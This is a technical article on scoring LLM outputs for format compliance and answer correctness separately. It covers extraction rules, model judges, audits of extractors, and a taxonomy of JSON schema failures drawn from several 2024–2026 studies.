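To compare how compliance varies across wordings, a tester needs to score the format and the answer independently, so that a change in one does not affect the other's score. A typical accuracy figure mixes the two, because a correct diagnosis under the wrong key gets the same zero as a wrong diagnosis. Both scores can be computed from the same outputs. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from general models, and few of the studies vary the prompt.

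### From the contract to a cross-table

The first step is to write down the output contract before running any tests. The clinic's contract might have four rules: the whole reply parses as JSON, the result is a single object, its keys are exactly "answer" and "explanation", and both values are non-empty text. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends breaking vague quality requirements into separate checks like these, and running them with deterministic programs wherever the output is structured. Every wording of the prompt has to state every rule. Borderline cases, such as a code fence around otherwise correct JSON, also have to be decided before testing, because a tester who decides after seeing the results can push the score either way.

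The model then answers every test case under every wording, and the tester stores each raw output with its prompt and the reason generation stopped. Without the stop reason, the tester can easily mistake a reply that was cut off for a sign that the model didn't know the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and changed only the cap on output length. The model scored 51.6% at 256 tokens, with 59% of replies cut off, and 93.2% at 1,024 tokens.

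Storing outputs also makes scoring mistakes easy to fix. During the work on *SEPAL* (2026), a method for combining several models, one rule for yes/no questions was too narrow to match replies of the form "A: Yes". The researchers corrected the rule and rescored every affected output without running the models again. They record the parser version in each result file.

Next, a program checks the format of the raw text and records a pass or a fail. It should use the same parser and schema as the production software. If that software strips code fences before parsing, the checker should too, and otherwise it should not.

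The tester then applies lenient extraction to every output, valid or not. The extractor receives the question and the output but not the correct answer, which could bias it. It returns "none" if the output contains no answer or two conflicting ones. For valid outputs, the tester scores the value under "answer", since the clinic's program would file that value. Comparing it with the extractor's result also tests the extractor, although only on the easiest outputs.

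Scoring the extracted answer against the reference is a separate step with its own rules, such as accepting "iron deficiency anemia" as a match for "iron-deficiency anaemia". The last step is to count, for each prompt wording, how many outputs were valid and correct, valid and wrong, invalid and correct, and invalid and wrong.

Researchers may need to check format separately even when they are not studying it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long models can keep an accurate running sum. Before attributing the failures to poor execution, they checked separately that badly formatted answers were not the main cause.

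### Four rates and three wordings

Let F mean that an output keeps the contract and C that its answer is correct. The counts give four rates:

- P(F), the share of outputs that keep the contract
- P(C), the share with a correct answer in any form
- P(F and C), the joint success rate, which strict scoring reports as "accuracy"
- P(C given F) = P(F and C) / P(F), the accuracy among valid outputs only

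In this invented example, the clinic's model answers 1,000 cases under each of three wordings.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, correct | 760 | 320 | 360 |
| Valid, wrong | 190 | 80 | 40 |
| Invalid, correct | 40 | 480 | 300 |
| Invalid, wrong | 10 | 120 | 300 |
| P(F) | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| P(C) | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| P(F and C) | 76% | 32% | 36% |
| P(C given F) | 80% | 80% | 90% |

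The model gets 80% of the diagnoses right under both wordings, but its strict accuracy falls from 76% under wording A to 32% under wording B. The whole drop comes from format errors, which leave 480 correct diagnoses in outputs that the clinic's program can't use. Someone who saw only the strict accuracy might conclude that the model had lost medical knowledge.

Wording C is more misleading. Compared with wording B, strict accuracy rises by 4 points and accuracy among valid outputs by 10, but the share of all diagnoses that are correct falls by 14 points. This could happen if the model kept to the JSON on routine cases and switched to prose on hard ones. P(C given F), which is the accuracy a tester reports after discarding unparsable outputs, would then be measured on an easier set of cases.

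In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), which of two models scores higher depends on whether unreadable replies are counted. Ovcharov showed models the answer options from a Ukrainian judges' exam without the questions, to find out how often they could guess correctly. In a pilot of 199 items, Claude Haiku gave no readable letter on 27, and its reported accuracy covers only the other 172. Adding up the reported subgroups gives 68 correct answers for Haiku and 77 out of 199 for Claude Sonnet. Haiku is therefore slightly ahead if its unreadable replies are excluded (39.5% against 38.7%) and behind if they count as failures (34.2% against 38.7%), though these differences are small enough to be chance.

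Without lenient extraction, the form check and strict accuracy still limit where P(C) can lie:

P(F and C) ≤ P(C) ≤ P(F and C) + 1 − P(F)

For wording A, this gives a range of 76% to 81%, which may be good enough. For wording B, the range is 32% to 92%, which is too wide to be useful. The more often a wording breaks the format, the more the content score depends on the extractor.

An imperfect extractor can therefore make answer accuracy appear to depend on the wording. Suppose the extractor makes no mistakes on valid outputs but finds only 90% of the correct answers in invalid ones. Measured accuracy would be 79.6% for wording A (760 + 36) and 75.2% for wording B (320 + 432). True accuracy is 80% for both, so the extractor causes the entire 4.4-point gap.

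### What extraction rules get wrong

The simplest extractor is a *regular expression*, a pattern such as "the letter after 'Answer:'" that a program searches for in the text. Different patterns can give very different scores. Verma saved one set of GSM8K outputs and scored it with three rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.4%, taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%, and looking for phrases like "answer is" or a closing equation gave 54.6%. The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate, since the last number can also match the correct answer by luck.

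Option letters are hard to extract because "A" and "I" are also English words. A rule that takes the first single capital letter reads "A low ferritin level points to option C" as A. *DiversityMedQA* (2024), a medical test for demographic bias, uses a pattern for single capitals that leaves out "I", but the article "A" could still match. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), on a model specialised in computer security, describes one rule that ignores case and doesn't require the word to end after the letter. If the rule also ignores the case of the option letter, it reads "Answer: a buffer overflow" as option A and "Answer: denial of service" as option D. Misreadings of the article all add to option A, so they don't cancel out, and prompts that lead the model to answer in full sentences will produce more of them.

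Number formats can also cause scoring errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a public script for scoring mathematics in several languages. The script treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1. A developer who translated a prompt and scored the replies this way could easily blame the model for the lower score.

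Good rule sets apply their patterns from most to least reliable. The extractor in *SEPAL* looks first for an explicit final-answer marker near the end, then for weaker claims, and takes the last match at the best level it finds. Its tests include explanations that mention "yes" or "no" without declaring an answer. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) accepts an option letter without a marker such as "Answer:" only if the reply contains exactly one candidate. Logging which pattern matched is also useful. *ABCD* (2026) reports these counts for MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and for most models the main patterns caught about 98% of outputs. If a reworded prompt sends a third of the replies to the fallback patterns, the counts reveal a change in format even when accuracy stays the same.

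Finding the answer is only half of the problem, because the comparison with the reference can fail too. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 general models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer, on 15 tasks. They compared rule-based scores with the verdicts of a large model that saw the reference answer, and split the difference into replies the rules could not parse and answers that failed the comparison afterwards. Some of their results, in points of accuracy:

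| Model and task | Total difference | Not parsed | Failed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions on a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Gemma kept the format almost perfectly on passage questions but still lost 29 points, mostly because its answers were wordier than the reference. Its outputs had the requested form and many of the answers were right, so this loss comes from the scoring method and reflects neither F nor C. Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking of all 36 models for a similar reason.

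### Trained extractors, model judges and people

A *trained extractor* is a small language model fine-tuned to pick out the answer. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared its own extractors with GPT-4 and with the rules in three popular test frameworks, using 4,482 outputs in which people had labelled the answers. In the table, "extraction" is the share of outputs from which a method recovered the labelled answer, and "verdict" is the share it correctly marked right or wrong.

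| Method | Extraction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in OpenCompass | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Rules in LM Eval Harness | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| Rules in UltraEval | 39.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

Verdicts are more accurate than the extracted answers they are based on, because some extraction errors don't change the verdict. Suppose the correct option is B, the model chose C and the rule extracted A. The model is still correctly marked wrong. But if an improved model chose B and the rule still extracted A, the verdict would be wrong. An audit should therefore check the extracted answers as well as the verdicts.

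The accuracy of rule-based extraction also depends on the prompt. The LM Eval Harness rules recovered 81% of the answers when most prompts prescribed a closing sentence, but only the 68% shown in the table when the prompts left the form open. For mathematics, the rate fell from 75% to 21%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, though the tasks and models also differed. In a rewording test, this dependence matters more than the average error rate, because an extractor that does worse under one wording produces a false wording effect like the 4.4 points above.

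Trained classifiers don't always outperform rules. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) compared small trained classifiers with plain word matching on about 2,000 replies to questionnaires and exams, and word matching did best. The classifiers learned mostly from artificial replies built from templates, while xFinder learned from real model outputs, which may explain the different results. Word matching can also fail. The researchers count the reply "1. sometimes" as no answer, because it mixes option 1, "never or seldom", with option 3, "sometimes". Their matching rule scores each option by the share of its words that appear in the reply, counting the option's number as a word. Option 3 scores a half and option 1 a quarter, so the rule would wrongly return option 3.

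*Model judges* are language models that read the question, the reply and usually the reference answer, and decide whether the reply is correct. They handle paraphrase far better than rules do, if the judge is good enough. On MMLU, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured 88.1% accuracy for rules, 98.6% for Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters, and 50.2%, about chance, for Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion. Their own trained judge, with only 210 million parameters, reached 98.5%. On CoQA, where models answer questions about a passage, rules scored 67.0%, the 14-billion model 80.9% and the trained judge 88.2%. Accuracy was measured against another model's labels, and people agreed with 97.5% of a sample of 3,212. The trained judge learned from the same model's labels, so part of its lead could come from picking up that model's labelling tendencies.

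Judge models grade much more accurately when they see the reference answer. According to the LessWrong post *new paper it is time to move on from mcqs for llm*, even the small Qwen3-4B agreed almost perfectly with human graders when it had the reference. OpenAI's o4-mini, a much stronger reasoning model, did far worse without it, because a judge without a reference has to solve the problem itself. But a judge that sees the reference may also be too lenient with a vague reply. It is therefore safer to have one model extract the answer without seeing the reference, and then compare the extracted answer with the reference.

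All of these methods are judged against human labels, but people disagree too. Stroligo and colleagues had four annotators label every reply and discarded the under 10% on which they differed. This gives clean labels, but an extractor is most likely to get the ambiguous replies wrong, so discarding them probably makes the measured accuracy of every method somewhat too high.

### Auditing an extractor by hand

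An audit compares the extractor's results with a person's reading of the raw outputs. It should sample valid and invalid outputs separately for each wording, because extraction is hard on the invalid ones and a random sample of 100 outputs from wording A would contain only about five of them. In the invented example, it makes sense to read all 50 invalid outputs from wording A, perhaps 200 of the 600 invalid outputs from wording B, and a few dozen valid outputs from each wording.

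The reader sees the question and the raw output but not the extractor's result, and writes down either the answer given in the output, "none" or "ambiguous". A second reader labels part of the same sample to show how often people disagree. Outputs where the answer changes halfway, or that contain several numbers or begin with an article, deserve extra attention, and any mistakes found there become test cases for the extractor.

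*LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, includes an audit of a language model used as an extractor. An evaluator checked 100 sampled extractions and flagged five, and a person then reviewed these and ten of the unflagged ones. One case was a clear error: the tested model had changed its answer partway through, and the extractor missed the change. Another was ambiguous, so the researchers put extraction accuracy at 98–99%. That figure relies heavily on the first evaluator, because finding no errors in ten unflagged cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% among the rest. If n sampled cases contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 error-free cases are enough to lower the bound to 1%.

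The audit can also correct the scores. Let s be the share of correct answers that the extractor leads the tester to count as correct, and t the share of wrong or missing answers counted as wrong. If the true rate of correct answers is p, the measured rate will be

q = s·p + (1 − t)·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For the invalid outputs of wording B, the extractor in the earlier example had s = 0.9 and t = 1, and it counted 432 of 600 as correct, so q = 0.72. The correction gives 0.72/0.9 = 0.80, which is the true rate. Both s and t have to be measured on the same wording and the same kind of output as q, and both carry the audit's sampling error. If the correction changes the conclusion, improving the extractor is safer than adjusting the numbers further.

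### The dispute over *Flaw or Artifact?*

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the published sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven general models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. Model rankings also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation for the four open models rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

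The conventional method for scoring multiple choice ignored the written reply and took the most probable answer option, as Shi and colleagues did for MMLU. This method is also fragile. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that the most probable first token often doesn't match the answer a chat model then writes, because the reply may open with "Sure" or a refusal. Verma scored one model's MMLU answers at 77.2% from the written text and at 21.1% from the probability of the letter in first position after a chat template. The gap between the two scores was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 points for a Mistral model.

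For multiple choice, Hua and colleagues therefore changed two things at once. They scored written answers instead of probabilities, and they used a judge instead of a fixed rule. A third condition, with careful rules applied to the written answers, would show which change mattered. Their results on MATH, a set of competition problems, suggest that rules can work well. The conventional method there tested whether the written answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference, and rankings were equally stable under both methods (0.96).

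The judge adds some variation of its own. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation across templates was 0.020 with Gemini as judge and 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as judge. To check the judge, three students each marked 3,600 answers. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's on most of the benchmarks, and least on questions about stories. Each student took about six hours, or six seconds per answer, which is ample time to check a chosen option but rather short for a free-text answer.

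A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions. In the human-marked sample, 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% did. At least one template therefore changed whether the answer was right on roughly a quarter of the sample's questions, even with greedy decoding, though Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter. The averages barely moved because some templates' gains offset others' losses.

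No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but two papers from 2026 are relevant to the argument. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) accepts the warning about rigid extraction and avoids both pattern matching and judges. Its models must write programs in one strict language, and the researchers run the programs on fixed numerical inputs. This method needs no extractor, but it only suits tasks whose answers a computer can execute.

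Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer evidence that wording has a real effect inside the model. A model turns a prompt into an internal vector h and computes the probability π of the next token from it. For two prompts with the same meaning, the difference in log probability has an approximate upper limit:

|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ · ‖Δh‖

The first factor is how steeply the log probability changes with h, and the second is the distance between the two vectors. In Llama3.2-3B, this distance grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the model moved equivalent prompts apart. A high upper limit doesn't prove that the difference is large, but forcing the vectors together at one layer reduced the measured sensitivity. The models were small and mostly old, and the outcome was the probability of the next token, the kind of measure that Hua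 and colleagues distrust. The two findings are compatible because wording can shift the probabilities a good deal without often changing which answer the model eventually writes.

Hua and colleagues' result concerns P(C). They instructed their judge to ignore explanations and consider only the final answer, and their templates specified different reply forms, from "I have chosen option [choice]" to none in particular. The study used no fixed contract and did not measure P(F). Such a judge would score the clinic's model at 80% under both wording A and wording B, so it would show no sensitivity to the rewording, even though the number of correct diagnoses that reached the clinic's files fell from 760 to 320.

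Whether a format failure is an artefact depends on what the test is for. A missing key is noise in a test of what a model knows about anaemia, and ignoring it improves the measurement, but it is a real failure if a program has to read the reply. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), which studies whether models abstain when no option is right, uses both a strict parser and one that forgives small variations. Its main results use the forgiving parser, which suits a study of judgement. A company testing a model for its invoice software should report the strict result first.

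In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) asked models to simulate software tools by predicting the message a tool returns and the changes to its stored data. In 20 cases where the tool call fails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the expected message only 15% of the time but predicted the stored data correctly every time. It had returned the error text without the status field and structure around it. Liu and colleagues call this an artefact of a formatting convention and rely mainly on the data score. A high data score was easy to get in these cases, since a failed call changes nothing, and it doesn't show whether the error text was right. Their reasoning is sound if another language model will read the message, because it can understand the error text alone, but code that checks the status field first would find it missing.

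The same applies to any repair step in production. If the clinic adds an extractor that accepts "diagnosis" as well as "answer", some outputs that used to fail now work, and the form check should accept both too. The extractor's own mistakes then enter the patient files, so testing the product now includes auditing the extractor.

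## Finding out why an output failed

An engineer can use P(F), the share of outputs that keep the contract, to see how often a model fails, but not what to repair. Suppose 40% of the clinic's outputs break the contract. If those outputs are all correct JSON inside a code fence, a few lines of code that remove the fence will fix them. If they have "diagnosis" where the contract requires "answer", removing fences won't help, and the engineer will need to change the prompt or the training data.

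Some failures are not clearly the model's fault. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) describes a pipeline that required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which begins with a digit. The identifier `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task included no instruction to use it. A validity rate counts this output the same as one with no JSON.

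### A sorting procedure

Verma's study provides most of a workable procedure. It uses Pydantic, a Python library that lists the errors in any data that doesn't match the fields, types and limits a developer has declared. A second program gives each failed output a main label, starting with the raw text. It checks whether the output opens with a code fence, then whether at least 20 characters of prose come before the JSON, then whether the model has copied the schema back instead of filling it in. It treats an object as a copied schema if at least two of its top-level keys are schema keywords, such as "properties" and "required".

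The program uses Pydantic's errors only if none of these checks applies. If an output has several kinds of error, the most frequent kind becomes the main label. The table shows the checks for the clinic, whose contract now also includes a confidence level, a diagnosis code and a length limit. The examples and repairs are illustrative, and the last column gives the number of failures with each main label in Verma's study.

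| Check | Example from the clinic | Likely repair | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fence | JSON between triple backticks | remove the fence and validate again | 681 |
| Prose before the JSON | "Here is the most likely diagnosis:" | ask for JSON only, or extract the object | 9 |
| Schema copied back | an object with "properties" and "required" | put a filled-in example in the prompt | 38 |
| Missing field | "diagnosis" in place of "answer" | repeat the exact keys, or retrain with them | 0 |
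| Disallowed value | "probable" where only "low", "medium" and "high" are valid | list the allowed values | 8 |
| Wrong pattern | a diagnosis code that starts with a digit | explain the rule in words, with an example | 126 |
| Wrong length | 430 characters with a limit of 400 | ask for shorter text, or raise the limit | 263 |
| Other parse error | a missing closing brace | look at the stop reason | 1 |

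The diagnosis has to start with the raw text because the validator's errors show only the consequences of what went wrong there. If the clinic's model copied the schema back, the validator would report that "answer" and "explanation" were missing. An early version of Verma's program checked the validator's errors first and labelled copied schemas as missing fields, which would have led an engineer to look for a forgotten key.

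The stop reason is worth checking even before the raw text. The single parse error in the table was an empty reply that had used all 4,096 permitted tokens, but the software had not stored the stop reason, so the cause remains a guess. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), a study of clinical notes, separates outputs in which a search found no structured object from outputs with a malformed one. Most of the first kind came from models that repeated the same text endlessly, which a firmer request for JSON is unlikely to fix. The kind of parse error also depended strongly on the type of prompt (an association of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1), so an engineer who sorts failures from only one prompt may prepare for the wrong kinds.

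The tester should record every rule an output breaks, because one output can break several. If the clinic's model returns an object inside a code fence with the key "diagnosis", the record should list the fence, the missing "answer" key and the unexpected "diagnosis" key. To find all three, the tester validates the output, removes the fence, validates again and stores both results.

Unexpected keys can help explain why an output failed. In *Less Is More* (2026), which describes small general models in a mobile app, a model asked for output in another language also translated the JSON keys, writing "palabra" instead of "word". A validator would report only that "word" was missing. Someone who also saw "palabra" would know to add an instruction to the prompt to keep the keys in English.

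Removing a fence can also go wrong. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of Markdown boundaries, includes fences that close too early and fences that never close. If the clinic's "explanation" contained a code block, a script that cut the text at the next backticks would break valid JSON. An unclosed fence may mean that the reply hit its length cap.

The validator's settings determine which errors it can find. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the paper on Interfaze's test, has a category for values of the wrong type, such as the text "42" in place of the number 42. Across models, 85.8% to almost 100% of values had the right type. Verma found no type errors, but may have missed some because Pydantic's default mode converts "42" to a number. That mode also ignores extra fields.

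### Similar failure rates with different causes

Verma tested nine general models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. All nine answered questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several sources, and six also answered questions from FinanceBench, a test on company finances. Each question took three steps, in which the model listed the entities in the question with an identifier for each, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. The prompt for each step included that step's full schema and an instruction to return only JSON, with no code fence. After a failure, the program sent the validation error back and asked again, up to three times. Each generation counts as one attempt, and 1,126 of the 3,997 attempts failed.

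Three of the models failed about equally often:

| Model | Attempts that failed | Main cause | Share of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | identifier breaks the pattern | 22 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | text over the length limit | 18 of 28 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | schema copied back | 29 of 40 |

The margins of error overlap, so the rates don't show which of the three models is most reliable. But the models need quite different repairs. Raising the length limits would remove most of Sonnet 4.6's failures and none of GPT-4o's. All 29 of GPT-4o's copied schemas came from the last of the three steps, which suggests starting with that step's prompt.

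For Sonnet 4.6, Verma showed that the limits alone were responsible for the length failures. The overlong texts exceeded the limits only slightly. For example, some notes had 251 to 315 characters when the limit was 250. When Verma revalidated the 178 stored outputs with much higher limits, all 18 length failures passed, and the total number of failures fell from 28 to 10. The outputs were the same, so the model's behaviour could not explain the difference. In a new run with the higher limits, 7.4% of attempts failed, and wrong patterns were now the main cause.

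Revalidating stored outputs takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do it before rewriting a prompt. But revalidation alone is not enough to decide whether the limit should change. If the clinic's database holds only 250 characters per note, the limit has to stay and the model has to write shorter notes.

A label can also cover two faults that need different repairs. The identifier pattern in this study set both the allowed characters and a maximum length of 31 characters, so the program labelled overlong identifiers "wrong pattern". Verma then ran two GPT-5.6 models with a looser pattern that allowed a leading digit. Failures caused by a leading digit fell from four to none, but overlong identifiers rose from four to ten. These numbers are too small to show that overlong identifiers became more common, but they do show that allowing a leading digit did not fix the length problem. A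 separate length rule would have made that obvious from the start.

In one case the output failed because the prompt didn't say that the identifiers the model listed in support of its answer had to match the same pattern. The validator enforced this rule, and GPT-4o mini's only unfinished run failed on it, even though each retry message included the pattern. Comparing the prompt with the validator rule by rule would find such gaps before any model runs.

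The main cause can change with the task as well. Claude Sonnet 5 failed 21.6% of attempts on HotpotQA and 21.1% on FinanceBench. Code fences accounted for 35 of its 43 failures on HotpotQA, but only 6 of 24 on FinanceBench, where length errors were the most common. A clinic that sorts failures by cause on short case descriptions should therefore sort them again before it uses the model on long patient histories.

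### Errors hidden under code fences

All 681 fenced failures came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. When Verma removed the fences and validated the contents, only 48.0% passed. The other 354 broke another rule: 327 had text of the wrong length, 26 had an identifier that didn't fit the pattern, and one lacked a field. Removing the fence fixed 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced outputs but only 290 of Haiku 4.5's 640.

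The cause of a failure is easier to find when the output contract is simpler. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 9B on school mathematics, with a prompt that asked for a JSON object with two keys. All 1,319 outputs had a Markdown code fence, so none was valid JSON. The original prompt did not mention fences, and adding a rule against them raised the share of usable, correct answers from 0% to about 80% on a separate set of problems. Haiku's prompt already contained such a rule, yet all of its 475 first attempts had a fence. Banning fences in the prompt is an easy first repair, but it needs testing on the model being used.

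A change to the prompt needs testing on the system's other tasks. Commey found that with a minimal prompt, Llama 3 8B passed none of 30 strict extraction tests, mostly because of code fences, explanations and malformed structures. Stronger format instructions raised the number of passes to 28. But adding generic rules to the prompts of another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reduced its passes on a test of cited answers from 26 of 30 to 9.

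Hidden errors can make a prompt change look as if it replaced one fault with another. Verma tried two other prompts with Haiku on HotpotQA. One repeated the ban on fences more forcefully, and the other added examples of right and wrong formatting. Here are the results as shares of all attempts:

| | Original prompt | Forceful ban | Formatting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
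| Code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Length error as the main label | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Length error under a fence | 23.4% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
| All length errors | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

The examples halved the share of fences but barely changed the total share of length errors. Length errors still rose by 8 points as a main label, because fewer of them occurred alongside a fence, which would have determined the label instead. Someone who saw only the main labels might wrongly conclude that the examples made the model write longer text.

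Anyone who compares reworded prompts can make the same mistake. If one wording produces fences and another doesn't, the main labels may show an effect of wording on length that doesn't exist, so the comparison has to include the length errors hidden by the fences. The forceful ban is nearly a rewording of the original prompt, since both required JSON without a fence. But Verma ran the new prompts after the original one and on only 30 of its 50 questions, so the table doesn't establish how much the wording mattered. The point about hidden length errors still holds, because it depends only on counting what the stored outputs contain.

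### A retry loop that reported the wrong error

*Validate-and-retry* means checking an output against the contract and, if it fails, asking the model again with the error message. It works best when the message describes the fault to fix, but the messages Haiku received often didn't. All 475 first attempts failed, and because they all had fences, the model received only a JSON parse error. On the second attempt, 240 outputs passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, no output had a fence, and every failure was a length error.

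Haiku used up all four attempts in 24 cases, 23 of them in the step that gathers facts. Each of these 24 failed on length at the end, and the first attempt had already exceeded the same limit under its fence. In 23 of the cases, the sequence was:

| Attempt | Output | Error sent back to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fence, text too long | invalid JSON |
| 2 | fence, text too long | invalid JSON |
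| 3 | no fence, text too long | text exceeds the limit |
| 4 | no fence, text too long | none, as no retries remain |

The prompt's schema contained the limit from the start, but the model had only one attempt left when an error message first mentioned it. Verma proposes removing the fence before validation and sending back whatever errors remain. This would have changed the content of 354 of the study's 1,101 retry messages.

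Nobody has tested this change on the same pipeline, and the existing results are mixed. Haiku eventually produced a valid output in 451 of the 475 cases, many of which had started with a hidden length error, so it can often shorten its text. But the 24 unresolved cases all included at least one message about the length limit, and Haiku still exceeded it, though these may just be the cases where the text is hardest to shorten.

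### How far to trust the counts

Haiku produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without it, the failure rate drops from 28.2% to 9.3%, and the share of failures with a fence drops from 60% to 17%. The overall ranking of categories therefore mostly reflects Haiku's failures, and comparisons within a single model are more informative.

Verma also wrote the sorting program and did all the hand labelling used to check it. In the first check, Verma could see the program's label, and their labels matched on 140 of 144 failures. In a second check with the program's label hidden, they matched on only 69 of 100. The drop suggests that seeing the program's label influenced Verma's labelling in the first check.

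The 69% figure is weaker evidence about the program than it seems. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, the validator had measured a text as too long and Verma could not confirm this by reading it, but a computer counts characters better than a person does. Most of the others involved identifiers that broke the pattern or outputs with a second error under the fence. Nobody else labelled the outputs, so we don't know whether other people would find the categories clear.

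The study used Verma's own schemas and did not check whether the answers were correct. More importantly, all nine models were general-purpose, and fine-tuned models may well produce a different mix of failures. The clinic's original problem, a correct diagnosis under the wrong key, belongs to the missing-field category, which was never a failure's main label and appeared only once, in a fenced output.

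### Failures that fine-tuning may add

Sathish's *Pramana* model, which solves logic problems in six fixed phases, failed in ways the general models almost never did. A parser rejected six of its ten outputs. Two lacked the section on fallacies, one lacked the conclusion, and one lacked a required justification. The other two gave a type of doubt that was not on the permitted list. One of these was "vipratipatti_samshaya", which is the permitted value "vipratipatti" with the section name, Samshaya, added to it.

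None of the six failed outputs had broken Markdown or sections in the wrong order, so a syntax check alone would have passed them all. Ten outputs are too few to tell which fault is most common, but they do show that a test of a fine-tuned model should check for every required section and compare every label with the permitted list.

Truncation spoiled two of Sathish's other experiments, a comparison with the initial model and a test of different prompts. Both gave 0% format compliance in every condition, but they capped outputs at 256 and 128 tokens, and a full answer in this format runs to about 3,200, so the zeros can't be used to judge what fine-tuning did to the format. The figures for correct answers are uncertain too. The paper's main result is ten correct out of ten, but its breakdown by problem type adds up to only four. The format failures are therefore better documented than the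 claim that the badly formatted outputs contained correct answers.

Invented labels also occur in models trained on far more data. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, describe models that eBay fine-tuned to assign topics from a list of 112 to messages between buyers and sellers. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, used a label outside the list on 100 of 39,172 test examples (0.26%). It invented 29 different labels, most of them plausible, such as "shipping-issue". The smaller models invented labels less often.

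In production, eBay replaces frequent invented labels with the most similar permitted label or discards them. This keeps the output in the required format, but if the replacement is the wrong topic, a format failure that the software could detect becomes an error that it can't. The log should therefore keep the original label.

Fine-tuned models can also fall back on the format of their training examples, as those that Shi and colleagues trained on short answers did. *HobbyLM* (2026) gives two examples from a model with 500 million parameters that writes calls to software tools as JSON:

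- The training data contained only the first call of each conversation, and the model scored about zero on requests that needed several calls at once. Constrained decoding kept its syntax valid, so the fault lay in the missing calls.
- Adding longer conversations, which contained summaries in prose, taught the model when not to call a tool. But its score on simple requests that did need a call fell from 22.7% to 0.7%, probably because it had learned that replies are usually prose.

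Sometimes the training format is intentional and the validator is out of date. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) describes a model trained to write a block of reasoning before each tool call. Strict validators counted many of these outputs as parse failures, although the model chose the right function in 99.2% of 240 test cases. The raw-text check should have a separate category for reasoning blocks, because the fix may be to remove the block before parsing rather than retrain the model.

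Some faults fit none of these categories. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) includes two faulty outputs from the medical model MedGemma-4B. One is JSON with extra commas, which is an ordinary parse error. In the other, the model acted out a knee examination when it was supposed to explain a medical report. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, report that their German medical models mixed languages and became wordier after specialisation and merging. Under a strict contract, mixed languages could appear as disallowed values and wordiness as length errors.

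A failure in any of these categories may not be caused by fine-tuning, because general models also skip sections and invent labels. To check, the tester has to sort the initial model's failures in the same way. Pator (2026) comes close to this comparison in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, where models had to return a patient's current medicines as a JSON list for each of 200 artificial patients. BioMistral-7B, a Mistral model further pretrained on medical articles, gave unparseable output for 197 or 198 patients, depending on how the prompt presented the records. The general Mistral-7B did so for 3 to 11.

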